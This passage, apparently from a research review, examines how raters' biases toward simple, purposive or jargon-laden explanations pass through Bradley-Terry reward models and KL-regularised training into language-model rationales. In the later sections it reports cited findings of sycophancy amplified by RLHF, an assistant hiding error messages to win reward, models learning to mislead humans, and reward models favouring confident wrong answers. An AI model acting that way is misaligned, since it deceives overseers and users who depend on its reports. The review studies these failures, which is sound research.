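Stephan's point about response formats is less reassuring when raters have to pick a winner. Suppose that 80 out of 100 raters find two explanations equally good and pick at random, while the other 20 always pick the one with fewer unchecked effects. That explanation wins about 60 of the 100 comparisons, even though most raters have no bias.

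A preference for explanations that don't imply unobserved effects could discourage useful rationales. Suppose a user asks about a damp patch on the ceiling. One reply attributes it to a leaking pipe and adds that a leak would also have raised the water bill. Another attributes it to a blocked gutter, which would cause only the patch. If the two faults are equally common and the user hasn't mentioned the bill, the experiments suggest that raters will tend to prefer the gutter explanation. But the user could test the pipe explanation by checking the bill. A model trained on many such choices might learn to leave out implications that a reader could check. This is an inference, because the experiments on latent scope didn't measure it.

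### When a purpose explains something

A teleological explanation cites a purpose or function, and many are good. Lombrozo and Carey, in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, give the examples that we have hearts because they pump blood and telephones because they let us communicate. But it would be wrong to claim that rain exists so that plants can grow.

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a function explains why something exists only if it helped bring that thing about. Pumping blood explains hearts because animals whose hearts pumped blood well survived and passed those hearts on. Talking at a distance explains telephones because engineers built them for that purpose. Watering plants does not explain rain, because that effect plays no part in making rain fall. Lombrozo and Carey found that people apply this test. People also expect the process by which the function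 had its effect to follow a general pattern, as natural selection and deliberate design do.

People, including scientists, don't always apply the test well. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge one-sentence explanations as true or false. Some had 3.2 seconds for each sentence, and others had no time limit. The test sentences gave false purposes for natural phenomena, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe." The scientists with the time limit accepted more of these than those without one. Undergraduates and members of the public also accepted more under the time limit, and they accepted more overall than the scientists did.

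The sentences also included control items, which were true and false explanations of other kinds, such as the true statement that soda fizzes because it releases carbon dioxide. Hurried scientists remained highly accurate on these items, whereas they should have made more errors if they had simply become careless. Kelemen and colleagues concluded that people explain things by purpose by default, and that scientists suppress this tendency when they have time to think.

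A second study compared the scientists with humanities scholars and found no difference in how readily they accepted false explanations by purpose. Long education may make people more resistant to these explanations, but a career in physical science doesn't seem to increase that resistance further. Someone choosing raters for a chatbot's science answers could not rely on a science degree alone to remove this preference.

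### How much depends on hurry

Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether time pressure makes people accept more false purposes. Rottman, Zhu and colleagues, in *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, repeated the task in Mandarin with 105 students in Beijing to see whether the tendency came from Western religious traditions. Time pressure increased errors by 14% on the false purposes and 6% on the control items, and the difference between these increases was barely statistically significant. The students had little belief in gods, and how strongly they believed was unrelated to their errors. Those who knew more biology and geoscience accepted fewer false purposes. Rottman and colleagues also mention one unpublished study that failed to replicate the effect of time pressure.

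Liquin and Lombrozo (2018), in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, gave 171 adults a similar task online, with 4.2 seconds per sentence for the hurried group. Hurried participants accepted more false explanations by purpose, but they also got 20% of the control items wrong, compared with 10% for the unhurried group. Statistically, speed harmed both kinds of judgment equally. Time pressure may therefore make people worse at judging explanations in general, without making explanations by purpose especially attractive. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that shorter practice, a lack of breaks and the habits of online workers could have affected the result.

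The overall acceptance rate for false explanations by purpose has been more consistent. Liquin and Lombrozo's participants accepted 52% of them, close to the 47% that Kelemen and colleagues found among members of the public. Both groups did far better on the control items. But some participants may have read the sentences loosely. Trees produce oxygen and animals breathe it, so only the words "so that" make the sentence about trees false. Someone could press "true" without believing that trees produce oxygen for the benefit of animals.

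Some evidence also suggests that purpose is not a general default. Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise (2018), in *Young children’s learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations*, showed 60 preschool children pictures of ponds, caves and stars on an invented planet. One group heard that the caves were dark so that animals could hide in them, another heard that the caves were dark because they had no holes to let in light, and a third heard no explanation. The children learned both types of explanation equally well and applied them equally well to new objects. If they were primed to think in terms of purpose, they should have learned the explanation about hiding more easily.

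Raters normally have more than four seconds to read a reply, so the experiments without a time limit are the better guide to preference training. They suggest that more time will prevent some errors, but not that it will remove the appeal of every false explanation by purpose.

### Why some false purposes are convincing

People reject many explanations by purpose. Hardly anyone would accept, for example, that animals grow fur in order to smell things. Liquin and Lombrozo think people judge these explanations by structure-function fit, meaning how well a thing's form suits the proposed function. Fur is not suited to smelling, whereas the aye-aye, a primate from Madagascar, has a long, thin middle finger that is well suited to pulling grubs out of logs.

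Fit is a sensible clue because a close match between form and function seldom arises by accident, but it can mislead. A nose supports glasses well only because people designed glasses to suit noses. Earthworm tunnels let air into the soil very effectively, but worms dig them to find food and escape the sun. To distinguish these cases from the aye-aye's finger, a reader needs to know how each came about, which is often what the reader is asking.

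In the online experiment, participants later rated on a seven-point scale how well each form suited its proposed function. Each extra point multiplied the odds that they had accepted the false explanation by about 1.6 when they were in a hurry and by about 2.1 when they were not. The relationship held for both living and non-living things. It may look weaker under time pressure only because hurried answers are more erratic. There was no sign that people stopped relying on fit when they had time to think.

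People also seem to demand less detail about mechanism when an explanation cites a purpose. In other experiments, Liquin and Lombrozo showed participants two explanations of a biological trait, one of which gave more detail about how the trait arose. Participants generally preferred the more detailed explanation, but less strongly when both explanations also mentioned what the trait was for. The effect was modest, and it was not statistically significant in an experiment that replaced the traits with meaningless names.

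If raters behave in the same way, a model could compensate for a thin account of how something happened by adding a purpose that fits the facts. The risk is greatest for questions about nature, where a purpose can fit the facts well without having played any part in causing them. People usually do create tools, laws and computer programs for a purpose, so raters who favour explanations that mention it will often be right.

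### Irrelevant neuroscience

Some additions make an explanation more satisfying without explaining anything. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people tend to prefer longer explanations and ones that attach an empty label to the phenomenon. The best-studied of these additions is irrelevant neuroscience.

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues published the original experiments, which used psychological findings such as the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants read these explanations with an added remark that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal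 lobe. The remark doesn't explain why people make the mistake, and it fits both explanations equally well.

The participants were 81 novices, 22 students taking a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. Adding neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts. The experts found the good explanations less satisfying when they included neuroscience.

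In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) tested the effect again with 430 people, ranging from those who had not finished school to professors of neuroscience. People with less expertise again rated explanations higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience, and the effect shrank as expertise increased. Unlike in the original study, the neuroscience did not raise ratings of bad explanations significantly more than ratings of good ones. Experts rated bad explanations lower when they contained neuroscience.

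The same researchers had also used the curse-of-knowledge example in their lectures for years. Across 887 biology and biochemistry students, the good explanation scored 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, on a scale from −2 to 2. The bad one scored about zero either way. Results varied so much between year groups that the pattern became stable only after about 400 students, which is a reason to be cautious about the many small experiments in this field.

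Väth and colleagues were more struck by how little the quality of the explanations mattered. In the online study, good explanations averaged 0.89 on a scale from −3 to 3, and bad ones averaged 0.20, although the bad ones were restatements that explained nothing. Even some experts gave them two or three points. Ratings differed about as much between topics as between good and bad explanations. If raters have this much trouble noticing that an explanation is empty, training a model on their preferences would do little to reduce empty explanations, with or without brain scans.

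A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which Väth and colleagues cite, found that adding neuroscience had a mild but clear effect on how lay people judged material. The effect was stronger when people could compare the same material with and without the neuroscience, which is closer to how raters compare replies. It was also stronger on how satisfying people found the material than on how convincing they found it.

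Pictures of brains don't seem to cause the effect, although they featured in early accounts of it. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments with 385 students. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) note in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* that the irrelevant text raised ratings in those experiments and that adding a brain image raised them no further. The effect can therefore arise in plain text of the kind a chatbot writes.

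Length alone doesn't account for it either, according to several studies that Väth and colleagues cite. One possible reason is that people like explanations that refer to a more basic level of science, as when a statement about the brain accompanies a finding about behaviour. In experiments across several sciences, people gave higher ratings to explanations that contained such information, even when it was logically irrelevant. The prestige of neuroscience may also contribute. If the appeal comes from the more basic level, models could learn to add irrelevant chemistry to answers about biology and irrelevant physics to answers about chemistry.

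### Inherent properties

People also tend to explain a thing by its inherent features and neglect its circumstances, which psychologists call the inherence bias. For example, someone who sees an empty restaurant may conclude that the food is bad, when the real reason is that roadworks have closed the street.

Horne, Kobaş and Cimpian (2025), in *Historical and experimental evidence that inherent properties are overweighted in early scientific explanation*, looked for a bias toward inherent properties in science as well as in everyday thinking. They examined major changes of explanation in the history of Western science and found that the initial explanations favoured inherent properties, while later ones more consistently included context and relations. Seven experiments with 1,673 lay participants, both adults and children, showed the same bias. So did two experiments with 275 scientists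 from leading departments around the world, who gave too much weight to inherent properties when they explained unfamiliar phenomena. The study judged this weighting against established scientific understanding, so it was an error and not just a preference.

Horne and colleagues trace the bias to limits on attention and memory, which restrict the hypotheses people consider at first. A property of the thing itself comes to mind easily, and people may stop there. This makes the result harder to apply to raters than the experiments on scope or neuroscience. A rater who sees one reply about bad food and another about roadworks doesn't have to think of the roadworks without help, so the comparison may correct the bias. If both replies cite faults in the restaurant, the rater may not notice that other explanations are missing.

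## How a rater's preference becomes a training reward

To predict what a language model would learn from people's choices between explanations, we need to know which explanations they choose, how much reward a given preference produces, and how far that reward shifts the model. The standard theory of preference training has formulas for the last two. Both formulas describe an ideal case, so they show which way training pushes a model but not where any real model has ended up.

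### From choices to rewards

Developers usually turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score and that a rater's choice between two replies, A and B, depends only on the gap between their scores:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, or rewards, of two replies to the same prompt, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap r(A) − r(B). It is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as r(A) rises further above r(B).

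The formula implies that the odds of choosing A over B are exp(r(A) − r(B)), so the reward gap is the natural logarithm (ln) of the odds. If raters choose A twice as often as B, the gap is ln 2, or 0.69. If they choose it nine times as often, the gap is 2.20.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers fit a reward model with this formula, adjusting the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every reply to a prompt would not change them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a score as an absolute measure of quality.

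### From rewards to a trained model

Training then looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the model's replies have changed. The developer chooses β (beta), a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution. The best possible model takes each reply's starting probability, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out when we compare two replies:

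new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

The odds are the probability that the model gives reply A divided by the probability that it gives reply B. The same solution applies to direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Because exp(reward gap) equals the raters' odds, training multiplies the model's starting odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If β = 1 and the starting odds are even, the trained model gives each reply as often as raters would choose it, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. A smaller β, which means a weaker penalty, exaggerates the raters' preference. Xiao, Li and colleagues also show that with no penalty, a 51% to 49% preference is enough to make the model always give the majority's choice.

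### A worked example

For the user with the slow laptop and the loud fan, one rationale blames a single fault, and the other blames two unrelated faults and is twice as likely to be true. Raters who favour the single fault by a factor of 4, the figure Lombrozo estimated from choices between invented diseases, would still choose it at odds of 4 × ½, or 2 to 1. The less likely explanation would then get a reward 0.69 higher.

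The table assumes that the model starts out giving the two rationales equally often and that exactly one of them is true.

| Stage | Odds of giving the single-fault rationale | Share of replies giving it | Share of replies that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 44% |
| β = 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 40% |
| β = 0.1 | about 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 33% |

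A model that always diagnosed two faults would be right 67% of the time. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that would make a model choose each explanation as often as its raters do, instead of exaggerating their preference. That would prevent the result in the last row of the table, but the model would still favor the wrong explanation 2 to 1, as the raters do.

The starting odds matter too. If the model originally blamed two faults nine times as often as one, training at β = 1 would leave it blaming two faults 4.5 times as often. At β = 0.1, it would blame one fault about 114 times as often as two. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) observe in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with β as low as 0.001, the optimal model effectively gives only one answer. But as *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*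 (2026) explains, this kind of training only reweights replies that the starting model might already give.

A value of β also means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling both β and the rewards leaves the solution unchanged. The table uses the scale that the Bradley-Terry formula produces, so developers who rescale their rewards can't use it to look up their own results.

Strong optimisation amplifies correct choices as well as wrong ones. A fourfold preference for simplicity makes raters favour the less likely explanation only when the complex one is between one and four times as likely as the simple one. If two faults were five times as likely as one, raters would favour the two-fault rationale by 5 to 4, and training at β = 0.1 would turn that into about 9 to 1.

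This range depends on every rater having the same mild preference. Raters would also choose the single fault at 2 to 1 if half of them always picked it and the other half chose in proportion to the probabilities. Then raters would choose the single fault in most comparisons however improbable it was, and training would always favour it. Lombrozo's result when the pair was ten times as likely is evidence against half of raters always choosing the single fault, but the sample was small.

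### Accuracy and appeal in one reward

We can write the reward for a reply as

r = w × t + s

where t is how accurate the reply is, w is how much raters' choices respond to accuracy, and s is the reward it earns through appeal. In the laptop example, accuracy favours the two-fault rationale by 0.69 and appeal favours the single fault by ln 4, or 1.39. The reward model learns only the total, because the comparisons don't record the raters' reasons.

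Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) split the reward in a similar way in *Verbalized Sampling*, with typical wording as the appealing feature. They selected 6,874 pairs of replies with equal correctness scores from a dataset in which raters had also scored overall helpfulness. Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the language model used to measure typicality. Raters can miss errors, so equal correctness scores don't guarantee equal accuracy, but the result suggests that raters reward familiar text for more than seeming correct. That could help a familiar story like the one about air racing over a wing.

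Optimisation doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy for appeal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that a small amount of training makes a trait more common if, among the starting model's replies, the trait tends to go with higher reward. Applied to the formula above, their result means that average accuracy changes in proportion to

w × Var(t) + Cov(t, s)

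Var(t), the variance, measures how much the starting model's replies differ in accuracy. Cov(t, s), the covariance, is positive if more accurate replies tend to be more appealing and negative if they tend to be less so. Accuracy falls only if the covariance is negative and larger in magnitude than the first term. In the laptop example, where t is the logarithm of a reply's probability of being true, the first term is 0.12 and the covariance is −0.24, so accuracy falls.

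When appeal and accuracy are unrelated, training still improves accuracy as long as raters respond to accuracy at all. Accuracy is most likely to fall when raters can't tell accurate rationales from inaccurate ones, because w, the weight they give accuracy, is then close to zero and even a weak conflict between appeal and accuracy is enough to lower accuracy.

Stronger optimisation can reverse the result, because the result then depends more on the few replies with the highest rewards. Suppose a model has 100 possible replies, all equally probable before training. Ninety are accurate and have a reward of 1, nine are inaccurate and have a reward of 0, and one is inaccurate but so appealing that its reward is 2. At β = 1, training cuts the share of inaccurate replies from 10% to about 6%. At β = 0.1, where optimisation is stronger, training raises that share to more than 99%, almost all of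 it from the one very appealing reply.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then drew several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more replies, the ones they kept became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, so the reward gap correctly predicted the direction of the change. Selecting replies this way applies the same kind of pressure as training, though it is not the same process. The researchers did not test explanatory virtues such as simplicity.

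### What could weaken the effect

The formulas assume that raters choose according to fixed scores plus some random error. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that this assumption is used throughout the field but has known limitations. In their experiments, people compared routes taken by a simulated vehicle, and both training these people and rewording the question could change which route they preferred. The size of a preference therefore depends partly on how developers ask for it, so the factor of 4 from stories about aliens may not apply to preference training.

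Random differences between raters matter less than shared ones. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that if stress changed raters' judgments, shifts in random directions would tend to average out over many comparisons, but a shift shared by many raters would remain. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, without data on raters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes a similar point about automatic grading, where a model can learn to exploit a systematic error but not a random one. If the psychology findings apply to raters, the preferences for simple or purposeful explanations are systematic, so collecting more comparisons would only measure them more precisely.

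The reward model may also learn something other than what drove the raters' choices. If simple rationales in the data are usually shorter, it could learn to reward brevity. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models that exploit surface cues that predict raters' choices in the training data, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that standard pipelines can magnify subtle quirks of the data. The comparisons may also be too easy. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if every rejected reply is obviously bad, the data may teach a model about format but not about subtle truthfulness. The effect on rationales could therefore be larger or smaller than the raters' preference implies.

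Training may also stop well short of the ideal solution. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and developers have neither. The 1,000 to 1 ratio in the table is a target that a real model might never approach. Other rewards, such as automatic checks of the final answer, also affect what the model learns.

The most important assumption is that raters don't know which rationale is true. For the laptops that really do have two faults, if a quarter of raters check and pick the true explanation, while the rest still favour the single fault by 2 to 1, the two rationales tie. If half the raters check, the true explanation wins by 2 to 1, and training at β = 0.1 amplifies that to about 1,000 to 1.

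That calculation assumes the reward model can identify which laptops have two faults. If it can't, it learns only how often each kind of rationale wins on average. Because the single-fault rationale is sometimes true, raters who check will sometimes choose it too. Half of the raters would then have to check for the two kinds of rationale to win equally often.

Developers can get more from a few checks by using them to correct the reward. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) found that training a model on an exploitable reward model alone cut its arithmetic accuracy from 82% to 32%. When Wang verified 5% of the responses and used the results to correct the reward, accuracy reached 98%, the same as when every response was verified. In the laptop example, having 5% of raters check would change very little, because their choices would just be added to everyone else's.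 However, Wang's experiment verified only the answers, not the reasons given for them.

Raters often can't see everything they would need to check. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that training then favours behaviour that looks good given what raters see and believe. In the paper's example, an AI assistant fails to install some software and hides the error messages. A rater who takes the absence of errors as a good sign rewards the assistant for hiding them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correctness from both human approval and the training reward, and tests what happens when a model optimises that reward.

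### Five predictions

The formulas and the psychology together lead to five predictions about how preference training changes a model's rationales. All five are inferences, not measured results. They apply to replies that are otherwise alike in features such as length and tone.

1. Training will reduce the number of causes in rationales for simple questions like the slow laptop, where one cause seems enough, and increase it for complex ones like the fall of Rome, where several causes could each contribute. The prediction fails if training moves the number in the same direction for both kinds of question, or doesn't move it once researchers control for length. If raters stop preferring fewer causes when both rationales are equally easy to read, then training is rewarding clarity instead.

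2. Models will more often offer one cause that covers every fact the user mentioned, even when some of the facts are coincidences. Someone who mentions headaches, poor sleep and a new brand of coffee would more often read that the coffee explains everything. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because the broad explanations in experiments were often the more probable ones too. Researchers could add an irrelevant fact to a prompt and see whether the trained model works it into the explanation more often than the starting model does. If it doesn't, or if raters prefer replies that call the fact irrelevant, the prediction is wrong.

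3. Rationales will leave out implications that the rater can't check, since people tend to favour explanations with fewer unconfirmed effects. In the damp-ceiling example, the model would drop the remark about the water bill. There is a reason to expect the opposite, though. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) considers a model that has to say whether a program is correct. Tests can confirm that a program has a bug but not that it has none, so the reward also pays for "correct" on every faulty program that the tests miss. A false implication that nobody can check would be just as safe, and a model could add it to look thorough. The prediction fails if raters choose rationales with unchecked implications at least as often as the same rationales without them, or if training doesn't reduce how many of these implications a model states.

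4. False purposes and irrelevant technical detail will become more common when raters are hurried. The evidence on time pressure and false purposes is mixed. Extending the prediction to technical detail is more speculative, because the experiments on irrelevant neuroscience compared levels of expertise, not of hurry. To test it, researchers could randomly give raters more or less time and train a model on each set of choices. If both models add these features equally often, hurry is not what matters, even if the features are appealing.

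5. All of these effects will shrink where checking is cheap, for example where raters have a reliable source beside the reply or can run a quick test. Raters would then respond more to accuracy, which makes w larger. The prediction fails if raters who can easily check still favour the appealing but inaccurate rationale as often as raters who can't. That could happen if they don't bother to check, or if they check only the answer and not the reasons.

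A small study of raters could easily miss a preference that matters. At β = 0.1, a 55% to 45% preference can turn even odds into about 7 to 1, but researchers would need roughly 800 independent comparisons to have a good chance of distinguishing 55% from 50%.

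## What human preference data and reward models favour in rationales

The easiest way to test the five predictions is to look at choices people have already made. Public datasets contain many thousands of comparisons between chatbot replies, and anyone can download reward models trained on them. If raters favour certain kinds of rationale, that preference should be detectable in both the datasets and the models.

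### Which qualities go with winning

Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, asked which qualities of a rationale predict that people will choose it. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and pick the better of two models' replies, and from MT Bench, a set of test questions with human comparisons of replies. Many Chatbot Arena questions don't call for reasoning, so the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out the 1,367 mathematical and logical ones. They kept 80 questions from MT Bench.

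They then scored the replies on 12 attributes. Several concern accuracy, such as whether every step is correct and whether the arithmetic is right. Others include completeness, conciseness and grammar. Plausibility, defined as whether the rationale sounds right "regardless of truth", is close to appeal. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo) did most of the scoring, and the three lead authors scored a random sample by hand.

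Next, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the human votes from these scores. It consists of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the scores, and each new tree corrects errors of the earlier ones. To see which attributes mattered, they used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Suppose the classifier gives a rationale a 70% chance of winning when the average is 50%. SHAP might explain the 20-point difference by adding 12 points for correctness and 10 for completeness, and subtracting 2 for repetition. Averaging the size of these contributions over all the replies gives a ranking of the attributes.

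With four sets of scores and two datasets, there are eight rankings. The table counts how often each attribute came in the top five.

| Attribute | Rankings with it in the top five (out of 8) | Of those, rankings where a better score made winning less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 8 | 0 |
| Completeness | 7 | 0 |
| Informativeness | 7 | 2 |
| Plausibility | 5 | 0 |
| Conciseness | 5 | 2 |
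| Arithmetic accuracy | 3 | 0 |
| Consistency with the question | 2 | 2 |
| Faithfulness, self-consistency, lack of repetition | 1 each | 0 |

Encouragingly, correctness appears in every ranking, so people seem to reward accuracy, or something that goes with it, when they judge mathematics and logic. The rest of the table is less stable, and conciseness helped or hurt depending on which model did the scoring. Consistency with the question counted against a rationale both times it appeared. This is probably noise from the 80 MT Bench questions, since few people want a rationale that contradicts the question. The rankings also give only the order of the attributes, so the top attribute could have a large or small effect.

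Plausibility came first in both datasets, ahead of correctness, when GPT-4o did the scoring. But its scores for both attributes measured what GPT-4o judged to be right, so the ranking doesn't show that appeal matters more than accuracy. In an algebra example from the paper's appendix, the winning reply worked through the problem to a wrong answer, while the losing reply only repeated the question. GPT-4o gave the winner full marks on all 12 attributes and justified the plausibility mark by calling the steps mathematically sound. When both the voter and GPT-4o miss an error, the analysis counts the vote as a vote for correctness.

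Li and colleagues also ranked the models that had written the replies, using Elo ratings, a chess system that awards more points for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. They calculated a separate rating for each attribute, counting the reply that scored higher on that attribute as the winner. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-v1 took the top three places overall, as they did in the human votes. But Claude-v1 did badly on repetition, and GPT-3.5-Turbo beat GPT-4 on arithmetic accuracy and self-consistency in MT Bench. A developer who looked only at the overall votes would have missed these weaknesses. The models date from 2023, and raters may find it harder to spot errors in current models' replies.

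### Confidence and missed errors

Some qualities of a reply make its errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers give an overall score to news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models, and had another group mark specific errors in the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

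The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, and checked some of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text was assertive. They also thought the cautious texts contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

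Another part of the study suggests why this happens. Some crowdworkers saw replies that the model had written for a different request, and they marked these as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. People seem to form an overall impression and let it affect their judgment of the details. A developer who asks raters to score accuracy separately may therefore still get scores that are influenced by a reply's appeal.

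Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hosking and colleagues caution that they can't tell which causes which. Raters may like assertive text, or they may call text assertive because they think it is good.

Later work finds the same tendency in reward models. All the models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. So a rationale that expresses uncertainty tends to lose reward whether or not its answer is right. An adjustment described in the paper reduced the problem. Afterwards, the models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could already rank the answers correctly, and uncertain answers higher where they couldn't.

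Human raters are less consistent about hedging. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for features that distinguish winning replies from losing ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a complicated numerical signal into a few recognisable features, and estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning with length held equal. Cautious, noncommittal framing lowered the chance by 21 percentage points on Chatbot Arena. In HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points. But in PRISM, where people discussed contested topics such as abortion and religion, expressing uncertainty and asserting definite opinions both lowered it, by 10 and 8 points respectively. Those raters wanted the model to engage with the topic in a balanced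 way.

### Length, jargon and agreement

Singhal and colleagues, in *A Long Way to Go*, found that raters' choices in preference datasets correlate with reply length. Longer replies often contain more information, so this doesn't mean that people prefer length itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports a test that separates length from information. GPT-4o rewrote replies to 100 questions to produce pairs that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, and three people compared each pair. When they reached a clear majority, they chose the longer version 34% of the time, while four reward models chose it 60% of the time on average.

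Some rewrites added needless jargon, such as one that changed a statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". People chose the version with jargon in 21% of pairs, but the reward models chose it in 48%. In a sample of the comparisons used to train those models, when only one of the two replies contained jargon, that reply won 54% of the time. Jargon in ordinary replies probably comes with expertise or suits a technical question, but the reward models learned to favour it much more than people do even when it adds nothing.

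The researchers corrected much of this by changing the training data. They took comparisons in which neither reply had the unwanted feature, rewrote the losing reply to include it, and trained the reward models further on these pairs. After training on 500 such pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the models chose the version with jargon about 23% of the time, close to the human figure. Their average score on a general test of reward models fell by about 0.9%.

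Reward models don't always exaggerate human preferences. They chose replies with list formatting 90% of the time, about as often as people did. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Sharma and colleagues that optimising models for human preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy. In the rewritten pairs, however, people chose the more agreeable version only about half the time, and reward models chose it slightly less often. But these rewrites made a reply's tone more validating, whereas the sycophantic replies studied by Shapira and colleagues endorsed a mistake.

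The appeal of agreement also depends on who is judging. According to Movva and colleagues, Reddit users preferred replies that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while raters in the Community Alignment dataset preferred replies that didn't.

Raters generally want some explanation. In the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, a brief reply without explanation or guidance was 28 points less likely to win, even with length held equal. On Reddit, though, recommendations with details and a rationale did hardly better than recommendations without any justification, with the two features changing the chance of winning by 4 and 3 points respectively.

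### Why correlation can't separate appeal from quality

Suppose that in 100 comparisons, the longer reply is the accurate one 70 times. Raters who always chose the accurate reply and ignored length would still choose the longer reply 70 times. Raters who knew nothing about the subject but moderately preferred long replies could do the same. We can't tell from the record of wins and losses which kind of raters we have.

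A reward model that can't detect accuracy will learn to reward length in both cases. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't influence raters. When training pushes a language model towards longer replies, the model can pad inaccurate ones too, so length stops being a sign of accuracy.

Movva and colleagues give an example from Community Alignment, where mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 points. The remarks were irrelevant to what the users had asked, such as how to build a website. The raters were not hostile to the environment, since three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices might still penalise mentioning sustainability in an answer about power stations, where it is relevant. Similarly, raters might reject second causes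 because many of the ones they saw were wrong, and a reward model could learn to penalise a second cause that is real.

Analysts can try to control for accuracy statistically, but they need a good measure of it. If a scorer gives full marks to flawed algebra, the accuracy score partly measures appeal. Movva and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because correctness might dominate the choices. That suited their purpose, but it removed the questions on which appeal and accuracy would be easiest to tell apart.

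The better solution is to edit replies so that only one feature changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this in both directions. For each pair of replies, a language model proposes features that might explain why one got a higher reward. A rewriting step then adds each feature to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it.

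Most of the proposed explanations failed. GPT-4o's passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. After He and colleagues trained smaller models on the results of such tests, those models' explanations passed 38% to 48% of the time. Clumsy edits may have caused some failures, but the low pass rates suggest that reading a few winning replies and guessing why they won is unreliable. The tests also show only what influences the reward model. Researchers would have to show people the edited replies to find out what influences human preferences.

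### Inside one preference model

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 blog post, describes a search for the features that a reward model (also called a preference model) uses internally. The model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers applied sparse autoencoders to six of its layers and found about 32,000 features in each. They then switched off individual features and measured how much the reward changed.

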